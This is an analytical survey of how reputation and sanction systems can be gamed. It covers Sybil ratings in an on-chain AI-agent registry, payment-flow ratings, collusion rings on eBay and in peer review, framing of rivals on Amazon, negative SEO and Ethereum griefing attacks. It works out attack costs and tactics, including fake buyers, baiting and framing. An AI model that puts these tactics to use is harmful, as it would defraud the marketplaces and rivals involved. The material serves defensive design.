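A score is *robust* if a few hostile ratings can't move it arbitrarily far. The registry accepts ratings from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸. The most-rated agent has 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that mean to zero. If the registry limited ratings to between 0 and 100, pushing the mean below 90 would take 171 ratings of zero, costing about $0.46 to $9.41 at the median fee, depending on the blockchain.

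Most agents have only a few ratings, so their scores are far easier to move. Even with such a limit, the median agent needs one more perfect score to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents need five or fewer. These figures cover only labels that reviewers seem to use on a 0–100 scale. An attacker doesn't necessarily need extra identities, because the mean counts every rating separately. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

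*Groundedness* means that each rating reflects a real interaction. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings include neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues also searched Base for the type of payment agents normally use. Only 6.2% of the reviewers had ever made such a payment to anyone.

Requiring raters to make a real payment would help, but less than it seems, because agents often charge about a cent. A rival could buy the service once and then leave a zero with proof of payment. The requirement would also prevent bystanders and anyone the agent refused to serve from leaving a rating.

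Even a record that contains only verified results can mislead. Xia and Wang simulated a system that assigns tasks to agents based on their record in each skill. When an agent had little or no record in a skill, the system used evidence from related skills. An attacker with a perfect record in one easy skill could capture the tasks that required a target skill in which it had no record.

*Economic soundness* means that manipulating a score costs more than it can earn. Posting a rating costs $0.0027 on Base, and the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times as much. The comparison is rough because it leaves out agents with no payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, and because a rival who ruins an agent's score won't necessarily gain its customers. But posting a rating costs so little that even a small chance of gaining something would cover it.

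### Who is rating the agents

To estimate how much of the feedback came from Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first money. They flagged reviewers whose wallets shared a first funder, directly or through a chain of other wallets, and then recalculated the scores without those reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
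| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of an attack | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with flagged ratings | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on the score, where other ratings remained | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

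A shared funder is suggestive but not conclusive, because two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may also have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they don't mention excluding exchanges, so the flagged shares may be too high.

The behaviour of the largest groups is harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total. Nearly three-quarters of the group's ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one then became inactive. Xiong and colleagues think such patterns look more like automated seeding, in which software fills the registry with ratings, than like independent reviews.

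The last row of the table might suggest that the fakes promoted agents on Ethereum and attacked them on the other two blockchains. Promotion on Ethereum is plausible. Flagged ratings there reached 81% of the agents with a valid file and a declared service, which are the agents customers would be most likely to hire. When those agents also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised their scores by a median of 15.9 points.

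The negative figures for the other two blockchains could arise without slander. A program that gives everyone 70 lowers the mean of any agent that other reviewers rated at 90, whatever its operator intended. Mixing rating scales could have the same effect. On Base, 957 ratings labeled "miner-vouch" each have the value 1, apparently meaning yes, but a plain mean counts each as 1 out of 100. Evidence of slander would have to be more specific, such as low ratings concentrated on the competitors of whoever funded the reviewers.

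The effect on scores is also measured only for agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, of which there are 164 on Ethereum, 154 on BNB Smart Chain and 2,677 on Base. For most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base, removing the flagged ratings leaves no score to compare. Users who check the registry there usually see a score that a few operators produced, and they would have little to distinguish an honest complaint from the other ratings.

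### Ratings based on payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) attempts to build a rule of the kind Cheng and Friedman recommend, using payments instead of ratings. Its dataset contains 66.1 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that buyers made through x402, a system that lets AI agents pay for online services automatically. The median payment was one cent.

Suppose Ann has paid a translation service $4 and is looking for a mapping service. Ben has paid $8 to the translation service and $8 to one mapping service, and Carol has paid $1 to each. Anduin treats each payment as a pipe whose width is the amount paid. The mapping service's rating is the *maximum flow*, the most that can run from Ann through the translation service, then Ben and Carol, to the mapping service. Only 4 can leave Ann, so the rating is 4.

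This makes many services tie, because the flow often can't exceed what the buyer has spent. Ramji and colleagues therefore tried two looser versions. One calculates the flow through each fellow customer separately and adds the results, which gives 4 through Ben and 1 through Carol, for a total of 5. The other, the amplified version, multiplies the width of Ann's pipe by the number of fellow customers who use both services, which makes the pipe 8 wide and the rating 8.

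An attacker who owns a worthless mapping service can create thousands of fake buyers and have them pay it any amount, because the attacker gets the money back. But a fake buyer affects Ann's rating of the service only if it has also paid a service that Ann uses, and the attacker can't recover that payment. Ramji and colleagues prove that the rating can't exceed the total that the fake buyers have paid to services Ann uses, no matter how many identities the attacker creates. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't own any service Ann already pays and that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's service.

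Ramji and colleagues took 90 days of payments and looked at 813 buyers who tried an established service for the first time in the following 30 days. They measured utility by how often each rule ranked that service first, and cost by the least an attacker would have to spend to promote a new service to these buyers.

| Rule | Correct first choice | First place with all 813 buyers | Top 25 with all 813 buyers | First place with the largest buyer |
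|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 | $1.86 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 | $289 |
| Flow added up by customer | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 | $289 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 | $291 |

The amplified version predicts buyers' choices about as well as counting fellow customers does, and winning first place under it costs 23 times as much. The $8,259 equals 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent over the 90 days. Plain maximum flow has the strictest guarantee but predicts buyers' next choices poorly.

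Attacking a single rich buyer is much cheaper in relative terms. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. The real cost may be lower than calculated, because an attacker who pays honest services for work it needs anyway, such as translations, gets part of the influence for free.

Anduin can't help a buyer with no payment history, and a new service stays unrated until one of the buyer's fellow customers pays it. Both newcomers face something like Friedman and Resnick's dues. The 813 buyers were also a tiny, unusually active minority. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 made any payment in the following 30 days.

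All of these costs are for raising the attacker's own rating. Fake buyers can't lower a competitor's rating however much they spend, because an extra payment can increase the capacity of a connection but never reduce it. They can only push the competitor down the list by promoting other services above it.

Anduin protects against slander because it has no way to record a complaint. So a customer who pays for a bad translation and never returns still counts in the translator's favour until the payment drops out of the 90-day window. This could be common, since 51.1% of the buyer–service pairs have only one payment.

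One could add complaints and weight each by the flow from the reader to the person complaining. In the example, Ann would give Ben's complaint a weight of up to 4, and a fake buyer would have to pay the translation service $4 to get the same weight. But unless each complaint used up some of that weight, the attacker could pay once and then accuse every rival in the market. Ramji and colleagues did not test such a system.

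## Groups that protect their members and punish outsiders

Checking that every account belongs to a different person exposes Sybil identities, but not a sanction ring of real people with their own accounts and histories. AI agents with different owners can form rings too. Members praise one another and punish outsiders, and they can also confirm each other's accusations.

Suppose twenty equally good caterers on a booking site each have ten honest ratings that average four stars, and five of them form a ring. Each member gets five stars from the other four, which raises its average to 4.3. Each outsider gets one star from all five, which lowers its average to 3.0. Most of the gap comes from the attacks, because praise can raise a four-star average by at most one star.

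### Why agreement stops being evidence

People usually trust an accusation more when several others confirm it. If one report in ten is false, and reporters lie or err independently, the chance that three reports are all false is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If the three reporters coordinate so that they always make the same report, the chance is 1 in 10, the same as for a single report.

An observer seldom knows which case applies. The last column of the table assumes a 5% chance that the reporters are a ring.

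| Chance that all the reports are false | Independent reporters | A ring | 5% chance of a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reports | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 168 |
| Ten reports | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 |
| Two reports, plus one from a person with no ties to the others | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 690 |

Even a small suspicion of collusion removes most of the value of extra witnesses. Going from three reports to ten hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining risk is that the ten are working together. Replacing one of the three with someone who certainly has no ties to the others helps much more. These figures probably understate the risk from rings, since a group that formed to lie would do so more than one time in ten.

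Some rating systems can't check the facts, so they reward people whose ratings agree with other people's in informative ways. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* points out that this approach, called peer prediction, assumes that raters don't collude. Raters who do collude can agree on their ratings in advance and may then earn rewards for lying.

### What holds a ring together

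A ring lasts only if its members would rather support one another than freeload. Suppose each member gets support worth 10 a month, and a benefit next month is worth 0.9 as much as the same benefit today. Supporting the others takes effort and risks exposure, so a member might accept their support and give none in return. If the others notice and expel the freeloader within a month, members do better by staying loyal as long as the effort and risk are equivalent to a loss of less than 9 a month. If the others take a year to notice, that limit falls to 2.8 (10 × 0.9¹²).

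Rings therefore work better when members can check on one another. A public sanction record that names every reporter makes this easy. Hiding the names would make it harder, but would also make the ring harder for everyone else to spot.

Competition authorities often break up price-fixing cartels by sparing the first member who confesses, and a platform could do the same with a sanction ring. Suppose future membership is worth 20 to each member, and exposure ends the ring and brings each member a further penalty of 50, which the first to confess escapes. A member is then better off confessing if the ring would otherwise have a chance of exposure above 20/70, or 29%. If investigators have a 10% chance of exposing the ring without a confession, a member is better off confessing once the chance that somebody else will confess first exceeds about 21%.

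Large rings are more fragile under a leniency rule. To have reason to confess, a member of a ring of three must think each of the other two has about an 11% chance of confessing. In a ring of eleven, a 2.3% chance for each of the other ten is enough. Without leniency, members have little reason to come forward, because confessing brings on the penalty they want to avoid.

However, leniency gives people a new way to make false reports. Somebody who never belonged to a ring could falsely confess to being in one and name competitors as the other members. The platform would need evidence that is hard to fabricate before it punished anyone the confessor named.

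### Fear of retaliation on eBay

A ring can also keep honest people quiet, because anyone who reports a member can expect bad ratings in return. The best measurements of this effect come from eBay, where sellers retaliated individually.

For years, eBay let the buyer and the seller rate each other after a sale as positive, neutral or negative, and it published each rating immediately. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions held in 2002. Buyers left ratings in 68% of them, and 99% of those ratings were positive.

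Dellarocas and Wood tried to work out what traders who left no rating had experienced. Buyers rated the seller in 74% of the auctions where the seller also left a rating, but in 48% of the others. Buyers might have been returning a favour, or both parties might have stayed silent after a disappointing sale. To separate these explanations, they used the order and timing of the ratings, then looked for the mix of hidden experiences and reporting habits that best fitted the data.

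They estimated that buyers were satisfied with 78.9% of sales, mildly dissatisfied with 20.4% and very dissatisfied with 0.7%. When the seller had not yet posted a rating, a satisfied buyer had a 68% chance of leaving one, compared with 2.6% for a mildly dissatisfied buyer. Very dissatisfied buyers usually complained, and became about 2.5 times as likely to do so at any given time once the seller had left a positive rating. A seller could rate a sale only once, so these buyers no longer risked a bad rating in return.

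The estimate depends on traders having either rated honestly or said nothing. It would be too low if some unhappy buyers left positive ratings out of fear, and could be too high if both parties often stayed silent for some other reason, such as not bothering to rate cheap items.

Later data show that some buyers did hide their dissatisfaction. In 2007, eBay added detailed ratings that only buyers could leave and that sellers saw only as averages. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, compared these with the open ratings for the same sales. About 15% of buyers who gave the worst detailed rating, and 30% of those who gave the second-worst, gave the seller a positive open rating.

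Buyers had good reason to be careful about leaving negative open ratings. When a buyer gave the worst detailed rating and a negative open rating, the seller responded with a negative rating 46.8% of the time. When the open rating was positive, the seller did so only 0.4% of the time.

Bolton and colleagues found that when both parties to a sale left a bad rating, the seller's came second more than 85% of the time, typically within a day of the buyer's. Not every such pair involves retaliation, because a bad sale can leave both parties angry. But Bolton and colleagues also ran a laboratory market in which buyers paid automatically, so sellers had no grounds for complaint. The correlation between the two parties' ratings was still 0.90 when the seller rated second, compared with 0.36 when both rated at the same time.

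Retaliating also gave sellers something to bargain with. eBay removed a buyer's and seller's ratings of each other if both agreed, so a seller could offer to withdraw an undeserved negative rating if the buyer withdrew a deserved one.

Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of the cases in which both parties left a rating. The figure is low partly because buyers avoided provoking retaliation, so it greatly understates how much honest criticism the threat suppressed.

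### What happened when sellers lost the power to retaliate

In May 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers leave neutral or negative ratings for buyers. When it announced the change that January, it said sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers. It had considered revealing both parties' ratings at the same time, but chose to keep the open system and restrict sellers.

Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, examined eBay's electronics sales from July 2007 to July 2009. Before the change, sellers answered 37% of the neutral or negative ratings that came first with one of their own, compared with 0.04% of positive ones. (In the coin auctions of 2002, they had answered 44 of 223, or about 20%, but coin dealers may behave differently from electronics sellers.)

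Negative ratings of sellers fell by 50%, low detailed ratings by 19% and disputes by 17%, even though complaining had become safer. The fall in disputes is especially useful evidence that service improved, because disputes don't depend on how willing buyers are to leave bad ratings. Hui and colleagues also conclude that service improved, and they attribute between 49% and 77% of the improvement to low-quality sellers leaving or selling less, and the rest to sellers treating buyers better.

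Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users in five product categories. Sellers' average detailed rating rose by 0.06 stars from 4.71, with a rise of 0.09 stars for the lower-rated half and 0.03 for the others. Sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate, so Klein and colleagues attribute the improvement to better behaviour.

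Part of the disagreement comes from the samples. Klein and colleagues chose their users a year before the change, and Hui and colleagues argue that sellers who had lasted that long were less likely to leave. A bad seller can also lose business without leaving. When Hui and colleagues applied their method to Klein and colleagues' data, they attributed 48% to 58% of the improvement to bad sellers losing business.

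Both studies suggest that fear of retaliation had been protecting bad sellers. But neither could compare its results with a similar part of eBay that kept the old rule, and Hui and colleagues acknowledge that other changes on the site could have contributed to the results. The new rule also stopped sellers from warning one another about dishonest buyers, which makes it easier for buyers to use the kind of threat that Barron and Guo describe.

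Distorted ratings can still be informative. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) fitted a model to eBay data and estimated that after 25 sales, buyers could correctly identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time. Fear of retaliation may be most harmful before a seller has a long record.

### Punishing back and punishing the generous

*Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) describes an experiment in which retaliation undermined cooperation. Players could contribute to a shared fund and then pay to punish one another. In one version, they could also punish anyone who had punished them. About a quarter of punishments provoked retaliation, and cooperative players became less willing to punish free-riders. Cooperation collapsed, and these groups earned less than groups that couldn't punish at all.

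Some people also punish those who contribute more than they do, which Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) call *antisocial punishment*. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, they ran the same game with 16 groups of participants around the world. Players received 20 tokens per round in teams of four, and each token they contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the team. Players could then spend one token to take three away from another player.

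Players in some places punished only low contributors, while players in others punished high contributors just as much. In some of those places, this antisocial punishment was heavy enough to cancel the benefit that punishment usually brings to cooperation. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

Revenge may partly explain why players punished their most cooperative teammates, since a free-rider can guess that the generous players punished free-riding. The players had no agreement to do this, but on a public sanction record, the penalties they imposed could look much like those of a sanction ring. Newcomers might learn from them that contributing is wrong.

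### Collusion rings in peer review

Computer science conferences are well suited to collusion rings because many reviewers also submit papers, only 15% to 25% of papers are accepted, and careers depend on acceptance. Littman (2021) described one ring in Communications of the ACM without naming the conference.

The authors involved told one another the titles of their papers, although reviewers weren't supposed to know who wrote them. They hid their connections, asked to review one another's work, and then praised it. Some lobbied the people who supervised the reviews, and members occasionally sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered. Some members temporarily changed their names on the conference's website during discussions, perhaps to avoid a reputation for backing weak papers.

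These members could harm outsiders without giving them bad reviews. When a conference limits the number of papers it accepts, each weak paper it accepts takes the place of a better one.

Littman hoped that publicity would encourage junior researchers to come forward if senior colleagues had trapped them in a ring. A junior member may gain little from the ring but fear what their supervisor will do if they leave, so they would need protection from the supervisor as well as leniency from the conference.

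Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* reported that three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of such rings. After the article appeared, other researchers told Littman they had seen the same behaviour elsewhere in computer science, and some alleged that it also affected the review of US research grants. These reports don't show how common the rings are.

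### Telling a ring from a community

The obvious way to find a ring is to look for people who support one another unusually often. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested this on *bids*, the requests reviewers make for papers they would like to review. A bid doubled the score used to match a reviewer with a paper.

Jecmen and colleagues used two datasets of reviewers' bids on papers. One had 596 reviewers and came mostly from real bids at a 2021 conference. The other had 2,483 reviewers and simulated bids. The researchers treated all the original bids as honest, added artificial rings of colluding reviewers, and ran several programs that search for groups with an unusually high density of bids.

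When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the group named by the best detection program overlapped with the actual ring by only 31% on average. The overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. A program that named ten people, five of them colluders, would score 33%.

Rings that bid less heavily could evade detection by every program and still succeed fairly often. In the two datasets, undetected colluders reviewed up to 30% and 24% of the papers by other members. Up to 54% and 35% of these colluders had at least one paper reviewed by another member.

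These groups are hard to detect because honest specialists behave similarly. Ten researchers who work on the same narrow problem will want to read one another's papers, and they may sincerely think their approach is the best. They may also rate outsiders' work lower because they disagree with its methods.

Suppose a conference has 100 honest groups of this kind and one ring. A program that always catches the ring and flags only 10% of the honest groups would flag eleven groups, ten of them innocent. Jecmen and colleagues warn that a false accusation could damage researchers' reputations or get their papers unfairly rejected. A rival could also accuse an honest group of being a ring and cite the group's real pattern of mutual support as evidence.

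Conferences can make collusion harder without identifying the colluders. In 2021, AAAI, a large AI conference, prevented pairs of authors from reviewing each other's papers. But a longer loop gets around this rule, as when Ann reviews Ben's paper, Ben reviews Carol's, and Carol reviews Ann's. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies how to assign papers without creating such loops. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) simulates collusion strategies that include loops of one-way bids.

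Restrictions of this kind also block some honest matches. In a small field, the people in the loop may be the most qualified reviewers.

Data on expertise, review assignments and scores can help investigators separate a ring from a community. *CABAL* (2026), which simulates rings whose members have similar expertise, suggests first predicting each reviewer's bids from their expertise. Investigators could then check whether suspicious bids led the bidders to review one another unusually often, and whether their scores differed from other reviewers' scores for the same papers. If two members gave a paper 9 out of 10 and three unconnected experts gave it 4, that would be more suspicious than the bids alone.

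Even this could be a sincere disagreement between schools of thought, and *CABAL* recommends treating such signals as a reason to investigate, not as proof of misconduct. Hidden ties are stronger evidence. Two researchers may admire each other's work because they share the same taste, but that doesn't explain why they failed to declare that they work together or exchanged the titles of anonymous papers.

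A reputation system can also score people by the weakest of several signals instead of the average, so that members of a collusion ring benefit from praising each other only if they improve every other signal too. In simulations for *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, this made rings lose rank once they went beyond small-scale cheating. But honest accounts' ranks also matched the quality of their work less closely, and the simulated system rarely settled whether criticism was justified, because it seldom had the necessary evidence.

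## Getting a rival punished under the real rules

A sanction ring usually depends on false accusations, which an investigator can in principle disprove, but someone who provokes a sanction against a rival may not have to lie. Suppose a marketplace forbids paid reviews, and a lamp seller's competitor buys fifty obviously fake five-star reviews for the seller's lamp. The reviews do break the rule, so a verifier who checks the complaint will confirm it. To protect the seller, the verifier would have to find out who bought the reviews, which the listing doesn't show.

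The chance of success, π in the payoff condition for false reports, therefore stays high even with a good verifier, so the penalty for rejected reports hardly matters. The attacker's payoff is reduced mainly by what it takes to stage the violation.

In *baiting*, the attacker goads or tempts the target into a real violation. In the 2006 World Cup final, the referee sent off Zinedine Zidane for headbutting Marco Materazzi, who had insulted him. On a marketplace, a competitor could pose as a customer, offer a good review in return for a discount and report any seller who accepts. The target still chose to break the rule, and enforcers usually punish them for it. American criminal law has an entrapment defence, but it generally covers only people whom government agents induced to commit a crime. Baiting is unfair because, when many people occasionally break a rule, those with enemies are the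 most likely to be caught.

*Framing* means faking evidence of a violation the target didn't commit, as with the lamp. *Forced failure* means making it impossible for the target to comply.

### Framing sellers on Amazon

Much of what is publicly known about sellers framing rivals on Amazon comes from a 2018 article by Josh Dzieza of The Verge. According to the extract in The Lowdown Blog's *Self-Dealing In the $175 Billion Amazon Marketplace* (2019), as Amazon got tougher on fake reviews, some sellers found it more effective to buy them for competitors than for themselves.

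Other crackdowns had similar results. Longreads (2019) reports that Amazon became more vigilant about safety after hoverboards started exploding in 2016, and that sellers then bought one another's products, set them on fire and posted the photos in reviews. Amazon also gave trademark owners tools to quickly take down sellers they accused of infringement. A seller called Harris had trademarked his survival watch but not the name of his seller account, so somebody else trademarked that name. *Fraudulent Tactics on Amazon Marketplace* (Schneier, 2018) quotes a passage saying that the evidence of ownership was a photo from Harris's own listings that showed his hands. The new trademark owner could then remove Harris from those listings.

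A harsher penalty gives the target's competitors more to gain from triggering it, so some of this was probably predictable. Fake reviews are also easy to buy. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes black markets that sell them openly, often through Facebook. In September 2026, Singapore's competition regulator alleged that one provider had served about 100 businesses, partly with AI-generated reviews, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). Most customers seem to want praise for themselves, so a platform that finds fake praise has good reason to suspect whoever benefits from it.

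Genuine transactions can also harm a seller. In 2023, an umbrella seller in eastern China received more than 1,600 orders from buyers who demanded refunds as soon as he shipped the goods. Over 100 bad reviews followed, some complaining of rust on a type of umbrella he didn't sell. One buyer told him that somebody had put them up to it, but nobody asked him for money, as an extortionist would have. His sales fell by a million yuan in a month, and his listing lost first place in its category. A verifier could have disproved the complaints about rust, but the refunds were real.

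Some attackers bribe the enforcer instead of supplying evidence against a rival. *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes consultants accused of paying over $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors. In return, the insiders allegedly suspended competitors' accounts and revealed details of Amazon's algorithms that helped the consultants flood competitors' listings with fake negative reviews. They also allegedly reinstated products that Amazon had suspended for good reason, including electronics flagged as flammable. Bloomberg's *Amazon seller reveals rare glimpse of shadow bribery market* reports that five people in the US were convicted and that people were still offering sellers inside access in 2026.

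None of this shows how often sellers frame competitors. Some of the accounts come from consultants who are paid to help suspended sellers, and a seller who did buy fake reviews has good reason to blame a competitor.

### Simulated fouls in football

Football is easier to study because replays often show what happened. A player who dives falls as if an opponent had tripped him, hoping the referee will award a free kick. *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans* (David, Condon and colleagues, 2011) reports on an observer's classification of the falls in 60 televised matches from six professional leagues, using slow-motion footage from several angles. Of 2,803 falls, 169 (6%) were dives, and nearly all the others resulted from contact with an opponent.

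Referees gave a free kick for 33% of the dives and 45% of the falls from real tackles. The second figure doesn't measure accuracy, because many tackles are legal. Referees punished none of the divers, but they gave seven free kicks and two yellow cards against players who fell from real tackles.

Diving itself has almost no downside, so a one-in-three chance of success makes it worthwhile unless the penalty for a failed dive is at least half as large as the gain from a successful one. But referees can't penalise every fall they don't reward, because in these matches that would have punished about 1,450 players whom an opponent had knocked over, along with about 110 divers.

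Referees rewarded a smaller share of dives in the zone nearest the opponents' goal, yet players dived there about twice as often as in any zone in their own half. Players apparently responded more to the size of the reward than to their chance of getting it. The six leagues ranked in the same order for how often players dived and for the share of dives that referees rewarded. Lenient referees may have encouraged diving, or players in some leagues may have been better at it.

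Referees were less likely to reward dives than tackles in the middle of the pitch, where David and colleagues assume referees spent most of their time. Further away, the difference was not significant. This suggests a verifier needs a good view of the act itself. The study predates video assistant referees, who can now check some of these decisions.

### Links and clicks aimed at a rival

Since incoming links affect a site's Google ranking, owners have a reason to buy or fabricate them. In 2012 Google introduced Penguin, an algorithm that lowered the ranking of sites with suspicious links. But anyone can link to any site, so owners began to worry that competitors would point spam links at theirs, a tactic called *negative SEO* (search engine optimisation).

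Google's help page used to tell site owners that "there's almost nothing a competitor can do to harm your ranking". In 2012, Search Engine Land's *Google’s New Stance On Negative SEO* reported that the page now said only that Google works hard to prevent such harm. The penalty was severe, since a whole site could suffer if part of it looked like spam. Search Engine Land also reported advice from Google's Matt Cutts that owners who cleaned up their sites and still didn't recover might have to start again with a new one. An innocent owner might therefore have had to use whitewashing, the tactic of escaping a penalty by taking a new identity.

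In September 2016, Gary Illyes of Google announced that Penguin would adjust rankings according to the spam it found, without affecting the whole site. Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin doesn’t penalize for bad links* reports his later explanation that the new version "managed to devalue spam instead of demoting". Search Engine Roundtable gave the example of a site that drops one page in the search results because its spam links no longer count, when it might previously have dropped ten. A site that never gained from spam links should therefore not drop at all.

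Google still lets site owners submit a list of links they want it to ignore. The list remains useful for dealing with penalties that Google's staff impose by hand, so hostile links could in principle still lead to one.

How much harm hostile links ever caused is disputed. Google's Gary Illyes said he had looked at hundreds of supposed cases of negative SEO and that hostile links weren't the real cause in any of them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Gary Illyes on Real-Time Penguin, Negative SEO & Disavows*. Google has an interest in saying so, but it can also see why a site dropped in the rankings, which the site's owner usually can't.

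Repeatedly clicking on the advertisements that a rival's website carries can also get the rival punished, because the website earns money from each click and appears to be inflating its own income. Repeatedly clicking on advertisements the rival has paid for harms it by using up its budget, but isn't a sanction.

In a subtler version that Schneier quotes from The Verge, a seller buys a Google ad for dog food that links to a competitor's shampoo. People click the ad and leave without buying. Amazon's algorithm detects that a smaller share of visits lead to sales and demotes the shampoo. The visitors are real people behaving naturally, and nobody files a report.

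### Making compliance impossible

Suppose a shop fines suppliers for missed deliveries, and its manager says that a supplier never came. The supplier says the manager refused to open the door. If nobody else was there, the shop's owner can't tell who is responsible.

The same problem arises on blockchains such as Ethereum. Participants called *validators* deposit money and vote on which transactions to accept. They earn rewards for voting and lose money if their votes don't arrive in time. An attacker who blocks or delays a validator's votes can therefore get it fined for being absent. *Max Attestation Matters* (Zhang, Li and Duan, 2023) showed that validators who followed Ethereum's rules could still be penalised in this way. An attacker with 29.6% of the deposits in a moderately large system could avoid penalties itself and keep the attack going until honest validators had no incentive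 to take part. *Routing Attacks in Ethereum PoS* (Doumanidis and Apostolaki, 2026) describes attacks that exploit both weaknesses in internet routing and Ethereum's rewards and penalties.

A validator that is cut off can lose influence as well as money. During long disruptions, Ethereum shifts voting power from validators that others can't reach to those that remain active, through a mechanism called the *inactivity leak*. *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2024) reports that the mechanism first took effect in May 2023.

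It is harder to punish a validator fairly for failing to vote than for signing two conflicting votes, because the conflicting signatures prove its guilt and a missing vote has no signature. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can't tell whether a validator refused to send messages to a small group or the group is pretending not to have received them. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) proves that a system of this kind can assign blame for a stall without risk to honest participants only if attackers control less than half of the system and the network is reliable more than half the time.

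Requiring a minimum number of complaints helps prevent false accusations if the threshold is high enough. If up to eight participants may be dishonest, a threshold of nine is too low, because eight liars need only one more complaint, from an honest participant who missed a message by accident. In tests by Cheng and colleagues with 2% of messages lost, a threshold of one more than the possible number of liars led to false accusations against 91.2% of honest participants. Requiring complaints from a majority reduced this to 0.002%.

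The system combines the majority requirement with a way for participants to compare and check which messages they received. Attackers can still stay below the limit. With 31 participants, for example, a dishonest one can ignore up to ten honest ones without punishment and is exposed only if it ignores an eleventh.

### When driving a rival out pays for the attack

Blockchain designers measure such attacks by their *griefing factor*, which is the victims' total loss divided by the attacker's cost. An attack that costs the attacker $1 and the victims $3 has a griefing factor of 3. If the attack costs nothing or makes a profit, the factor is infinite. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* explains that *griefing* is video-game slang for spoiling other people's play without benefiting from it. *PREStO* (2019) suggests the measure for attackers who don't care about a system's own rewards,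 such as someone who wants one cryptocurrency to fail so that another gains value.

*Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) shows how a change to the rewards can lower the griefing factor. Suppose 100 validators share 1,000 per round, and an attacker who runs 50 of them ignores the votes of ten others. If every validator whose vote counts still earns 10, the ten victims lose 100 and the attacker loses nothing. The paper's alternative cuts every reward in proportion to the missing votes. The 90 remaining validators then earn 9 each, so the attacker loses 50, the victims lose 100 and the other 40 validators lose a total of 40. The griefing factor is now 140/50, or 2.8.

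This calculation assumes the victims stay. In a *discouragement attack*, the attacker accepts losses to make others leave, then earns more from what they leave behind.

Suppose five sellers share a market worth 100 a month, so each earns 20. One of them spends 6 a month making a rival miss its deliveries, and the marketplace fines the rival 15 a month for this. The griefing factor is 2.5, and the attacker loses money as long as the rival stays. If the rival gives up after four months, the attacker has spent 24. The four remaining sellers now earn 25 each, so the attacker recovers the 24 within five months and profits after that.

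| What happens | Cost of the attack | Attacker's extra income afterwards | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival leaves after 4 months | 24 | 5 a month | 5 months |
| Rival holds out for 12 months | 72 | 5 a month | 15 months |
| Rival leaves after 4 months, new seller arrives 3 months later | 24 | 15 in total | Never |
| Only two sellers, rival leaves after 4 months | 24 | 50 a month | 1 month |

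Buterin derives a general condition for small attacks by someone who controls half of the validators. Let g be the griefing factor, p how steeply the reward per validator falls as more join, and k how steeply the reward needed to attract them rises. If the attack initially costs each victim 1, it costs the attacker 1/g for each validator it runs. As some validators leave, everyone who stays gets back p/(k + p), so the attack is profitable if

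p/(k + p) > 1/g

If the total reward is fixed, p is 1. If k is also 1, those who stay recover half of the initial loss, so any griefing factor above 2 makes the attack profitable. At a factor of 3, the attacker loses a third of that amount and gets back half. If p is 1/2 at the same factor, the attacker gets back a third and breaks even. A marketplace with a fixed number of customers resembles the more dangerous case, where p is 1.

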